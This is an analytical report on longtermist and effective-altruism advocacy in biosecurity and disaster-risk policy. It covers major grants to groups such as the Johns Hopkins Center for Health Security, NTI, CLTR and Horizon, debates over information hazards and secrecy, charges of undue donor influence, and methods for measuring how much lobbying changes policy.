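A cost-benefit test gives little support to some measures longtermists want, such as refuges, large shelters from which a few survivors could rebuild civilization, because they would save hardly anyone alive today. New Zealand is an exception, since measures that keep its society working would protect the people who pay for them. Elsewhere, Shulman and Thornley suggest that longtermists persuade citizens to pay for refuges. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year, which they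 think is enough for extensive refuges. In a survey they cite, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences. The experiment with the letters suggests that such concern is easier to raise than support for a policy.

Most of the proposals in this field therefore do not depend on longtermism, and an advocate for DNA screening or pandemic exercises can leave it out without misleading anyone. Shulman and Thornley argue, however, that longtermists should not urge governments, even in private, to go beyond what citizens' interests and moral commitments support, because people might suspect them of using the state to impose heavy burdens on the living. Voters and politicians may find cost-benefit analysis dull, but advocates can make their public case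 in other terms as long as the proposal would pass such an analysis.

The philosophy matters more when it decides which risks come first. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that one permanently ends humanity's prospects at about 0.1%. Someone trying to save lives now would therefore give nuclear war a higher priority than someone trying to prevent extinction, and would be slower to move money from nuclear war to AI. An official who asks an advocate what to worry about most should know which of these goals the advocate has. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience partly discloses its outlook by listing "some of the ideas of effective altruism" among its inspirations, though it does not mention longtermism there.

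The philosophy also matters for a few specific requests, such as the request in "Future Proof" that the Treasury stop discounting benefits merely because they come later. Some economists want the same change for other reasons, and Ord had already published his views in *The Precipice*. But the change would raise the value the Treasury places on everything that helps people in the distant future, including people who may never exist. The benefits to people alive today are not enough to justify it, so a minister considering it needs to hear the argument about future people.

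## How biosecurity and disaster-risk specialists received the newcomers

Biosecurity specialists had worked on epidemics and biological attacks for years before donors from effective altruism took up the subject. Two leading American biosecurity groups readily accepted the new money, as arms-control groups did, but some specialists objected to the newcomers' secrecy. Disaster researchers had a more basic complaint, that the newcomers studied only one part of what makes a catastrophe.

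### Money for two established biosecurity groups

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a think tank founded in 1998, already knew the subject well. In 2005 it ran Atlantic Storm, an exercise in which former senior officials played heads of state responding to a smallpox attack by terrorists. Open Philanthropy thought the center had influenced policy most around the time of the 2001 anthrax attacks. Since then, officials had lost interest, and the center had come to depend on government contracts that limited what it could work on and say.

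In January 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $16 million over three years for the center, its largest biosecurity grant until then. The center planned to spend about a third of its money and staff time on global catastrophic risks and the rest on general health security. Open Philanthropy accepted this split because systems such as disease surveillance, medicine stockpiles and emergency medical teams serve both purposes, and can stop a small epidemic before it becomes a global one. It also conceded that the center gave catastrophic risks a lower priority than Open Philanthropy did, and warned that some of the work might be controversial.

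The grant came to about $5.3 million a year, two-thirds of the center's expected budget of $8 million, but would raise that budget by only about $2.7 million. Most of the rest would replace money from the center's previous host and free staff from contracts they considered less important. The center gained independence from the government but came to rely heavily on one donor. NonProfit PRO's *JHU Center for Health Security Receives $16M Grant from Open Philanthropy Project* reproduces the center's own announcement, which described the subject more modestly, as "serious biological risks".

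Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2019) records another $20.2 million in funding, and Open Philanthropy added $10 million in 2023. The $3.9 million for a doctoral program, listed in Longterm Wiki's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, and two small grants for young professionals bring the total to more than $50 million.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) received at least $25 million for its biosecurity program. The first grant, $6 million in October 2017, paid for work in China, international norms for research that could be misused, and new ideas for detecting outbreaks. Open Philanthropy expected NTI to be less focused on global catastrophes than it was, with only a "moderate" interest in the idea. But a year later it recommended $1.9 million specifically for global catastrophic biological risks, according to Good Ventures' *Nuclear Threat Initiative*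 (2018). NTI announced that this money also brought in Jaime Yassif, the Open Philanthropy program officer who had handled the 2017 grants to both groups, as a senior fellow. By 2023 Open Philanthropy described all of a new $7.8 million grant as work on catastrophic biological risks, including safeguards on synthetic DNA.

The grants seem to have expanded the two groups' work without drawing them away from public health. NTI had been concerned with mass-casualty weapons since 2001, so catastrophic biological threats were close to its existing work. The same donor also funded ordinary preparedness, including $500,000 in May 2020 for NTI's work on Covid-19, such as an online tool for local decision-makers (Open Philanthropy).

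### Engineered pandemics or ordinary outbreaks

Toby Ord estimated about a 3% chance that an engineered pandemic permanently ends humanity's prospects this century, and about a one in 10,000 chance that a natural one does. Anyone who accepts those figures and cares mainly about extinction will spend very little on natural outbreaks. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, however, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 1%. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, put it at 0.01%.

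The gap between those two estimates is large enough to reverse the priorities, even for someone who ignores future generations. A 1% chance of losing eight billion people equals 80 million expected deaths, about four times the toll of Covid-19 if that pandemic killed 20 million. A 0.01% chance equals 800,000, one twenty-fifth of that toll. Including engineered outbreaks that kill millions but not everyone would raise both totals.

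Some specialists think biological weapons are so hard to make that the danger of attack is much smaller than the newcomers believe. One of the eleven unnamed experts in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* said that virologists need decades of training just to work with one family of viruses, and that you are "completely out of your mind" if you try to invent a new virus that kills a billion people. Others had long taken the threat seriously. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins center, published a paper with the microbiologist David Relman in 2015 on bioterrorism and pathogens that could cause pandemics. Open Philanthropy counted the paper among the center's most valuable work, and also cited a 2015 study in which experts disagreed considerably about how likely a biological attack was.

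Laboratory safety divided scientists differently. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, announced that he had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious between mammals. Opponents said that he was creating a danger. Supporters replied that health agencies needed to know which mutations to watch for in wild birds. Both sides could cite the same death rate. Of 860 people with confirmed H5N1 infections since 2003, 454 had died. That is 53%, compared with about 2.5% in the 1918 influenza pandemic, although the count of confirmed cases probably misses many mild infections.

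The priority also affects what governments buy. Hospitals and vaccines for known diseases help in ordinary outbreaks, while stockpiles of high-grade respirators make most sense for something far worse. Powered respirators for only 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion at $500 each, and they last about five years. Advocates who want a government to spend that much have to describe the disease that would justify it, which many of the newcomers are reluctant to do.

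### A joint paper on dangerous information

Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. In one example from biosecurity, public discussion of American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own program. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish recommend that readers of their guide to the subject also know the unilateralist's curse, a statistical argument for caution. Suppose ten researchers discover the same dangerous fact, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is about 65%, so the least worried researcher tends to decide whether the fact gets out.

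The best example of cooperation between the two sides is *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018). Four of its five authors worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the fifth, Gigi Gronvall, worked at the Johns Hopkins center. The paper argued that "both openness and secrecy can backfire in surprising ways" and used three disputes to show how.

- In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to control mouse populations altered the mousepox virus, and it killed vaccinated mice. Critics feared that somebody could do the same to smallpox. Two scientists at the same institution, Müllbacher and Lobigs, said that the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the work. But publication also showed that vaccines alone might not be enough, and prompted work on drugs.
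- An American advisory board recommended against publishing Fouchier's flu research and a similar paper by Yoshihiro Kawaoka. High-level meetings followed in several countries, but the two sides never settled the argument.
- In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not stop. They withheld its genetic sequence, so few other laboratories could work on a treatment. When some of them did get samples, their results contradicted the original findings.

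Paul Keim, a microbiologist who had chaired the American board during the flu dispute, wrote about the toxin case that "it is unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives". He accepted some secrecy, since his board had wanted to hold back the flu papers.

Lewis and colleagues advised scientists to consider the danger before doing an experiment, because a public argument about a finished paper advertises the information. They also advised considering who could misuse it. Publishing easy facts mostly helps defenders if the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, since those attackers probably know the facts already, but it may remove an obstacle that would have stopped most attackers if they are many and unskilled. They recommended releasing information in whatever way helps defenders most relative to attackers.

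Lewis and colleagues also considered the worst case. They leaned toward at least limited disclosure of the toxin, which they thought could be used for terrorism but would not cause a global catastrophe. They wanted much stronger reasons for publishing the mousepox work, because a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilization. How much someone wants to keep secret therefore depends partly on how likely and how severe they think an engineered pandemic would be. The paper gives no formula for weighing disclosure against secrecy, and a scientist and a security official could follow all its advice and still disagree.

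### Asking others to take the threat on trust

Relations were worse when newcomers asked others to accept a threat they would not describe. A philosopher who doubted their estimates wrote that senior effective altruists had refused to give him the details, saying these were too dangerous to share. He wrote that they had also rejected his suggestion to ask a government health agency or the CIA for an independent assessment. This is only his account. If it is accurate, withholding the details from him was reasonable, but rejecting an independent assessment is hard to defend, because an official with a security clearance could have checked the claim without publishing it.

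A researcher with a scholarship from Open Philanthropy made a similar complaint and collected others. In one, an adviser said that advocates who could not fully explain their reasons for a policy were making other people suspicious and causing a backlash. In another, a professor sympathetic to longtermism could not see how the newcomers expected to solve a problem they could not discuss.

Several of the experts 80,000 Hours interviewed agreed. One had found it surprisingly hard to learn what problem the job was meant to solve, and said that secrecy produced resentment and ridicule instead of cooperation. Another said that a few people had used these concerns to "accumulate a great deal of power and influence" in biosecurity, although their judgment was not good enough to deserve such trust. An expert who disagreed recalled that in the early 1940s the mere possibility of an atomic bomb was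 one of the most closely guarded secrets, and wanted to tell the public about biological threats only when there was no other way to reach the right people.

80,000 Hours does not identify which of the eleven experts belong to the effective altruism movement, so their answers cannot show that newcomers favor secrecy and older specialists favor openness. Critics of secrecy have a strong point about policy, because a voter or legislator cannot compare respirators with hospital beds if the main argument for respirators is secret. One expert, who works in government, noted that officials have rules for handling such information while academics mostly do not, and suggested creating a safe way for academics to pass it on.

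### Why disaster researchers distrust lists of hazards

Disaster researchers usually describe risk as a product of hazard (the event itself, such as an earthquake), exposure (the people and systems in its path) and vulnerability (how easily they are harmed). In January 2010 an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 killed at least 100,000 people in Haiti. Six weeks later one of magnitude 8.8, which released about 500 times as much energy, killed roughly 500 in Chile. Part of the difference was exposure, since the Haitian earthquake struck close to the capital, but Chile also had much stronger buildings.

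In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), Liu, Lauta and Maas, researchers at the University of Copenhagen, applied this model to existential risk. The university's research portal links the paper to its center for disaster research. They wrote that "historically civilisational collapses are boring", and thought the field had concentrated on spectacular hazards that could kill everyone directly and paid too little attention to why a society might fall apart after a smaller shock.

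This matters for policy. Suppose ten unrelated hazards each have a 0.1% chance per year of cutting off a country's food imports, and half of such interruptions would cause famine. The yearly chance of famine is then about 0.5%. Eliminating one hazard lowers it to 0.45%. Building up food stocks so that only a quarter of interruptions cause famine lowers it to 0.25%, and also helps with hazards nobody has thought of.

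Liu and colleagues classified vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some come with being human, such as needing food and air. Others come from failing to act, such as having no warning system for supervolcanoes, or from acting carelessly, such as relying on the same few staple crops everywhere. Governments create some on purpose, as when a country keeps its missiles ready to launch on warning and accepts a higher risk of accidental war in order to deter an attack. The last three kinds are mostly matters of law and politics, so a technical fix for one hazard may leave them in place while giving ministers an excuse to do no more. Liu and colleagues feared that the resulting safety would be "symbolic".

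The model is less useful for the most extreme hazards. No building code or food reserve would protect people from a disaster that destroyed the planet, and Liu and colleagues accepted that prevention is the only defense in such cases. People who think AI could kill everyone would put AI in the same group. The paper also does not estimate how likely the slow collapses are, so an official could not tell from it which of its examples, such as overfishing, inequality and badly designed computer chips, to deal with first.

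Vulnerability is hard to measure, too. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the Global Health Security Index, which NTI and the Johns Hopkins center published with the Economist Intelligence Unit in October 2019. It ranked the United States first of 195 countries for preparedness, but the country went on to report more deaths from Covid-19 than any other. Researchers can count laboratories and emergency plans more easily than they can predict whether people will trust the authorities, and Liu and colleagues also listed a lack of trust as a source of vulnerability.

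The critics were on good terms with the field. They had presented the paper at a conference of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2016, and Sundaram and Mani thanked Maas, among others, for help with their 2025 review.

### What they now agree on

The UN's disaster-risk office has since combined the two approaches. In 2022 it published a paper warning that a global catastrophe could undo development and past work on adapting to disasters, according to the abstract in P2P Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risk and Disaster Risk Reduction*. Its 2023 report with the Simon Institute and others still listed hazards, but chose those that would escalate "once paired with corresponding vulnerabilities and exposures". Stauffer and colleagues looked for hazards that affect several systems at once and overwhelm the usual response. The office then held an event calling on risk researchers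 to study these hazards (UNDRR).

It is unclear who did most to bring existential risk into disaster policy. One account from inside the movement gives most of the credit to James Throup of ALLFED and Virginia Murray, a public health specialist who led the work on the list of 302 hazards used in the 2023 report. If that is right, Murray, who came from the older profession, did as much as the newcomers.

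Both professions can support measures that help whatever the cause of a disaster, such as early detection of unusual outbreaks and plans for feeding people when trade stops. None of the eleven biosecurity experts argued for publishing step-by-step instructions, and even the most cautious would share information about threats with selected officials. Several, like Lewis and colleagues, rejected the idea that information is either safe or unsafe.

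Screening orders for synthetic DNA appeals to newcomers and specialists for similar reasons. Newcomers want it as a barrier to engineered pandemics, and one expert who considers such attacks extremely difficult said this is partly because suspicious orders can be detected. But the same expert complained that governments withhold some of the sequences they consider dangerous from the people who check the orders. Screeners cannot recognize sequences they have not been given, but sharing the full list with more companies increases the risk of a leak.

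## Funding from a few donors and the charge of undue influence

The Johns Hopkins center and the Nuclear Threat Initiative had staff, reputations and other funders before Open Philanthropy gave them money. The general advocacy groups started with almost none of these, and most have relied on one main donor at a time. Critics argue that this gives a few rich, unelected people a say in public policy.

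### Who paid for the general groups

The fullest public record is the list of grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended to its donors, mainly Jaan Tallinn, since 2019. The table combines these with grants from other sources. CLTR is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and ALLFED studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. Amounts come from the Fund's list unless the table names another donor, and they exclude pledges that depend on a group raising money elsewhere. A dash means only that these records contain no grant for that year.

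| Year | CLTR | Simon Institute | Global Shield | ALLFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1,898,000 | – | – | $1,154,000 |
| 2022 | $908,000 | $381,000, plus $820,000 from the FTX Future Fund | – | $427,000 |
| 2023 | $829,000, of which $769,000 from the Future of Life Institute | – | $550,000 from Founders Pledge's fund and six of its members | $1,159,000 |
| 2024 | $1,083,000, plus $5,119,246 from Open Philanthropy over three years | $364,000 | $424,000 | $113,000 |
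| 2025 | $527,000 | $400,000 | – | $30,000 |
| 2026 | $432,000 | $143,000 | – | $581,000, of which $562,000 from Dustin Moskovitz |

Until mid-2022, about two-thirds of CLTR's money came from Tallinn. The EA Forum's profile of CLTR lists over $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $100,000 each from the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Powoki Foundation, and over £1 million from an unnamed private foundation. Open Philanthropy then became the main donor. Its *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* records the August 2024 grant, which works out at about $1.7 million a year, three times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for 2025.

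Open Philanthropy also promised to match up to £3 million that CLTR raised from others, according to Good Ventures' *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. Matching rewards a group for finding new donors, but it also increases the main donor's share of the funding. If CLTR raises £3 million elsewhere, Open Philanthropy will have supplied £7 million of the £10 million total. CLTR would need more than £7 million from other donors to bring that share below half.

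The Simon Institute's funding is similarly concentrated. Open Philanthropy gave it about $730,000 a year for two years, roughly double what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave each year, so Open Philanthropy probably supplied about two-thirds of the institute's money. The FTX Future Fund had supplied a similar share at first. Global Shield began with seven funding sources, but the money from all seven came through Founders Pledge.

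The funders are also connected to one another. Open Philanthropy paid £900,000 toward Longview's operating costs, and Tallinn's process recommended another $1.4 million for Longview between 2022 and 2024. Tallinn's recent gifts to CLTR go through Founders Pledge, which also recommends CLTR to its own donors. In 2026 Moskovitz began giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process as well.

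Dependence on a few donors can make a small group's funding unstable. ALLFED's recommended funding fell by 97% between 2023 and 2025, then recovered because Moskovitz's money arrived. The timing of grants can also cause problems. The Fund recommended $171,000 for the parliamentary group in Westminster in the first half of 2021, around the time Sam Hilton stepped back because he could not raise money to expand. General preparedness is now a small part of what these donors fund. CLTR, the Simon Institute and ALLFED together account for less than 2% of the $63.64 million that the Fund expects its main 2026 round to distribute.

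### The FTX grants after the bankruptcy

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the Fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

Groups that had already received their money risked having to return it. Under US law, the people who wind up a bankrupt company can try to recover what it gave away in the previous two years if it was insolvent at the time and received nothing of comparable value in return. A charity may therefore owe money it has already spent on salaries. Effective Ventures, then the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX sources in 2022. It is unclear whether the Simon Institute returned any of its $820,000.

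### Private donors and public priorities

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argued in his 2018 book *Just Giving* that large-scale philanthropy turns private wealth into public power, that nobody can vote a donor out, and that tax relief makes other taxpayers share the cost. The tax point applies only partly to CLTR, which is not a registered charity and tells donors that gifts to it are generally not tax deductible. But donors can get the relief by giving through a charity such as Founders Pledge.

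Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of the Cambridge center on existential risk raised a similar worry about their own field in their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*. They argued that the most influential approach to existential risk depends on a moral view that few people hold and on speculative assumptions about technology. They also argued that a small and unrepresentative group should not decide for everyone which risks matter and which drastic measures are justified.

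Reich's book also contains the best reply. He thinks foundations can justify their place in a democracy by paying for long, uncertain experiments that elected governments and companies will not try, and letting the public decide afterward whether to adopt the results. Preparing for catastrophes suits this role better than most causes, since short terms of office are one reason governments neglect it. Donors paid CLTR to help work out a plan for a government Chief Risk Officer, and ministers turned it down, which is roughly the division of labor Reich recommends.

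Officials can reject proposals from donor-funded groups, as the cases in Britain, Congress and the UN show, but donors help decide which proposals officials see. The freedom to refuse is also a weaker defense against the charge of undue influence the closer the money comes to the decision itself. Oregon voters rejected Carrick Flynn, but a donor who spends $11 million on a primary is doing more than offering ideas for others to judge.

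### Paid fellows in Congress

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit, pays technical specialists to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law on exchanges of personnel lets non-profits cover such salaries. According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Open Philanthropy effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first group.

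By autumn 2023 Horizon had fellows working on AI or biosecurity for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to the majority leader's plans for AI legislation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license companies that develop advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the program a conflict of interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that licensing would protect the largest companies and that talk of extinction would distract senators from bias, misinformation and privacy.

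Horizon answered that it does not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk, does not direct them to particular offices and does not pursue policy goals. The evidence partly supports this:

- An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Horizon's current page no longer mentions the shared interest.
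- The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.
- Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation.

So Horizon does not appear to give fellows instructions, but influence could still come from who applies. A program that grew out of Open Philanthropy will attract people who follow its work, and an office short of technical staff will tend to hear what those people consider important. Horizon pays a fellow $113,000 a year, according to Grantable, a database of non-profit tax filings, so the office gets a specialist without paying the salary.

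Two of Horizon's profiles describe fellows who worked on limiting chip exports to China, a policy many effective altruists favor. One worked at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other at the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican whose office had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not tell the Washington Examiner whether the fellow had worked on it, and nobody has shown that any fellow wrote a clause at a donor's request. The Senate included the bill in its version of the defense act, but Congress left it out of the final one.

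The charge of financial interest concerns Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company, and Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy program officer, sat on its board. Open Philanthropy said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns into his philanthropic work. That removes the motive of personal gain, but a successful investment would still give his foundations more to spend on influencing policy. The donor and the company did not act together on licensing. Experts whose institutions took Open Philanthropy's money supported it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it looked like "picking winners".

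Horizon's defense is weakest on disclosure. Its director would not tell Politico what share of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* attributes $11.8 million of $30.1 million in recorded grants, or 39%, to Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The real share may be higher or lower. In 2024 Horizon received $10.9 million through National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, which manage accounts for individual donors and don't have to disclose whose account a grant came from. Horizon says its donors span the ideological spectrum, but outsiders cannot check that from its filings.

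### Research money and independent conclusions

Open Philanthropy has given larger sums to think tanks than to fellows. Politico reported that it gave $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and, in spring 2023 alone, $15.5 million to RAND to spend on AI and biosecurity at its chief executive's discretion. Meanwhile, Jeff Alstott of RAND was sending a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff, and he asked other recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said he made the request because the text was not final.

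In its 2024 assessment of catastrophic risk, RAND expressed doubts about an AI takeover, which a donor worried about AI would not have asked for. The grants paid for other work, so this is limited evidence, but it does count against the idea that a gift to an institution gives the donor control over all of its findings. Donors seem to have more influence over which questions get a research team.

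### Whether the groups hide their philosophy

The groups have not kept their views secret, but some describe themselves differently to donors and to officials. EA Funds' donation page for the Simon Institute describes it as supporting "longtermist actors" in dealing with international policy and putting "the value of the long-term future" in context for officials. But with diplomats, the institute's founders often began with Covid-19. A diplomat could find the donor page in minutes by searching for the institute's name, but without doing so might never learn why the institute cared more about some pandemics than others.

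Conservative critics make a harsher accusation about Humans First, a campaign for AI regulation that grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit. In April 2026, a month after an event that brought left and right together, Humans First relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, an ally of President Trump. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) quotes the publisher Jordan Schachtel, who thought the relaunched group was the same product in a new wrapper. Kremer replied that she had never taken Moskovitz's money and that he had not funded the Center for AI Safety for several years.

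Her account of Moskovitz is plausible, since Open Philanthropy gave the center an "exit grant" meant to last about a year. But it leaves out Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended nearly $1.2 million for the center and its lobbying arm in 2025 and 2026. Ruling out one donor is therefore a poor answer to the question of who funds the movement, though the recommendations do not show that any of the money reached Humans First or that Kremer's supporters are insincere.

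One of the critics, the Bull Moose Project, a group that supports Trump's agenda, says effective altruists spent $5.9 billion in six years. That total includes left-of-center political causes and non-profit grants in general, so it doesn't measure their spending on AI policy.

### Shared donors and dissent

When Cremer and Kemp released their paper, they wrote that some people in the movement had urged them not to publish it, partly for fear that the field would lose funding. They also wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators over it. Others may remember the conversations differently. Their account is still the best-known evidence that dependence on shared donors discourages criticism, because the pressure they described came from colleagues who worried about donors rather than from the donors.

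Retaliation is hard to find in the grant records. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list includes $145,000 for the Cambridge center in early 2021 and no later grant under its name. But it also includes $280,000 in 2024 for an AI program at the same university, and many other groups appear only once. The center may not have applied again. Self-censorship would not appear in such records, since a researcher who drops a critical paper does not announce it.

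The way the Fund chooses grants gives unpopular applicants some protection. In its 2023 round, described in Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), six advisers each stated how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, and how that changed as the applicant received more. An algorithm then gave out the money in parts, following each adviser's preferences in turn. An applicant can therefore do well with one enthusiastic adviser even if the other five are unimpressed, whereas a committee that needed agreement would probably turn it down. However, the donors' priorities guide the process, and the Fund names only the advisers who agree to it, so a rejected group may never learn who judged it.

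### Whether longtermism discounts people alive now

Longtermist calculations can make present needs seem tiny. In a 2013 paper, Nick Bostrom took 10<sup>16</sup> as a low estimate of how many people could live in the future if humanity survives on Earth. By that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives on average, so even a tiny reduction in the risk would outweigh almost any good done today. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired much of effective altruism, warned in 2021 that this view can shrink current problems to almost nothing and justify almost anything that improves humanity's odds of survival.

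The groups' requests to governments do not fit this fear well. Most of the measures they request would protect people alive today, and Shulman and Thornley's case for similar measures does not depend on longtermism. None of the groups has asked a government to impose serious hardship on living people for the sake of future ones. Moskovitz and Tuna have also given very large sums to global health, including malaria prevention.

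The objection is stronger when it is about what donors choose not to fund. Even then, donors' ethics explain only part of the choice. Someone who cares only about people alive today, but expects AI to kill them within 20 years, would also move money from food reserves to work on AI risk. Critics who want the money spent differently therefore have to dispute the forecast as well as the ethics.

### Other funders' practice and proposed safeguards

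Supporters often answer that industry spends far more. This is true for the general groups, since Meta alone spent about $24 million lobbying the US federal government in 2024, around 14 times what Open Philanthropy gives CLTR in a year. It is no longer true of election spending on AI, where Public First reported spending more than its industry-backed rival in 2026. The comparison also depends on whether it includes research grants and fellowships, which lobbying reports leave out. Open Philanthropy has spent as heavily on those as a large company.

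Paying for fellows is an old practice. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both cited as precedents TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has sent scientists to Congress since 1973. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* shows that Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress's foundation and $150,000 to the Association, so these examples are not wholly independent of Horizon, though the Association's program is decades older. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's health policy fellowship is a closer parallel, because a single foundation with strong views on health pays for people who work on health bills. Such programs are common, but critics have objected to others too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's principles on AI, compared Open Philanthropy's network to the one built by Eric Schmidt,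 the former head of Google.

Dependence on one donor is less common among established think tanks. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, publishes its donors every year and attributes its independence partly to their diversity. Its top institutional funders include the British and Canadian foreign ministries and two private foundations. Even the Arms Control Association relied on MacArthur for only a quarter of its budget. CLTR requires donors to accept in writing that they have no influence over the results of its work, and it names funders in its annual reports. The written condition should stop a donor from editing a report, but a director with one main funder will still know that the funder can decline to renew its grant.

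Stretton wants to bar fellows from working on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, and from drafting bills or briefing lawmakers when the funder could gain. This would prevent the conflict he describes, but it would also keep nearly every Horizon fellow from working on AI and every Robert Wood Johnson fellow from working on health, the subjects they were hired to explain. A narrower rule could keep them away from provisions that affect companies in which the funder has invested. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from. This would take little effort, and could include naming the original donors behind accounts such as those at Vanguard Charitable.

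Cremer and Kemp proposed that the movement split up its large funders, rely less on technology billionaires, give ordinary members some control over grants, pay for critical work and protect whistleblowers. Smaller funders would make a loss like ALLFED's less damaging, but they would still not answer to the public. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, suggested a partial remedy, saying that government offices should ideally have their own permanent technical staff so that fellowships like his would be unnecessary. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had done much of this work.

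## How much government policy the advocates changed

Critics who accuse these donors of undue influence assume that the money has changed policy, and so do donors who renew their grants. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, treats influence as a matter of whether a group's preferences caused the decision to turn out as it did. Establishing this requires working out what the government would have done without the group.

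### Why credit is hard to assign

It is hard to tell how much one advocate changed a policy, because several people or groups usually want the same change. In 2022 the British government lengthened the period covered by its risk assessment, after the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a Lords committee and the government's own chief scientific adviser had all criticised the old method. Much of the Centre's advice was also private, which makes its influence harder to trace.

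Advocacy groups, their funders and officials all have reasons to misrepresent how much the groups changed policy. The groups need donors to renew their grants, funders like Founders Pledge need to show their members results, and officials want to look independent. Dür quotes a survey of the research that contrasts groups' claims of impact with decision-makers' claims of "freedom from any outside influence".

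Luck also affects whether advocacy succeeds. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, Teles and Schmitt compared two long, well-funded American campaigns, one for health care reform, which became law in 2010, and one for a bill to limit carbon emissions, which never reached the Senate floor. They thought the difference might be mostly luck. They also noted that many groups claim to have been the decisive force behind any law that passes.

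A group can also have influence by preventing a change in policy, as Americans for Responsible Innovation did if it helped to stop the ban on state AI laws. Other groups get what they want without trying. *Structural lobbying power* (2026), based on a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic, notes that researchers know little about how often this happens.

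### What each method can show

Political scientists mostly rely on three methods. One is process tracing, in which a researcher uses documents and interviews to reconstruct the steps between a group's request and the government's decision. This method works well for ruling claims out. For example, the dates alone showed that Global Shield's meeting did not lead to RAND's assessment.

Process tracing works less well when the lobbying took place in private. A strict researcher will find a gap in the causal chain and may conclude that the group had no influence, so Dür expects the method to underestimate influence. A minister's account of the new risk assessment does not name the Centre, but this is only weak evidence that the Centre had no influence on it.

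Preference attainment, which compares what a group asked for with what it got, has come to dominate recent research, according to *Studying preference attainment using spatial models*. Of the eight British proposals compared earlier, the government adopted one, partly adopted four and refused three. If a partial adoption counts as half, the Centre got three out of eight. But that score treats all eight proposals as equally important, and two of the refused ones, the Chief Risk Officer and the independent institute, were central to the Centre's plan.

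The American law has the same problem. The Senate bill was titled *To establish an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk* (2022), but the final law creates no such committee. It does require the risk assessment, so whether the bill's backers succeeded depends on which part they cared about more. Preference attainment also credits a group for requesting something the government was about to do anyway, and Dür expects it to overestimate influence.

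The remaining method is to survey people. Surveys can pick up private conversations that leave no documents, but they measure reputation. Groups may exaggerate their influence to please their members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Dür reports that in EU trade policy, non-governmental organizations and business lobbyists complain about each other's power. Researchers who compared self-reported influence, reputation and preference attainment found that the three were distributed quite differently.

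Dür recommends combining methods. One technique he describes uses the group's own view, other players' views and the researcher's analysis. For Britain's five-year horizon, these three together suggest that the Centre made some contribution, but they do not show how large it was.

### Where each case stands

An advocate's success can stop at any of five steps: an official document mentions the risk or promises action, a law creates a duty, the government creates a post or spends money, officials do the work, and the risk falls. Governments do not always follow this order. Britain, for example, appointed a Head of Resilience without passing a law.

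The first step can be fairly easy. Specialists in catastrophic-risk policy told a food-supply researcher that a government with a plan on file may never use it when it is needed. They thought that inclusion in law meant little by itself, but that government funding probably depended on it.

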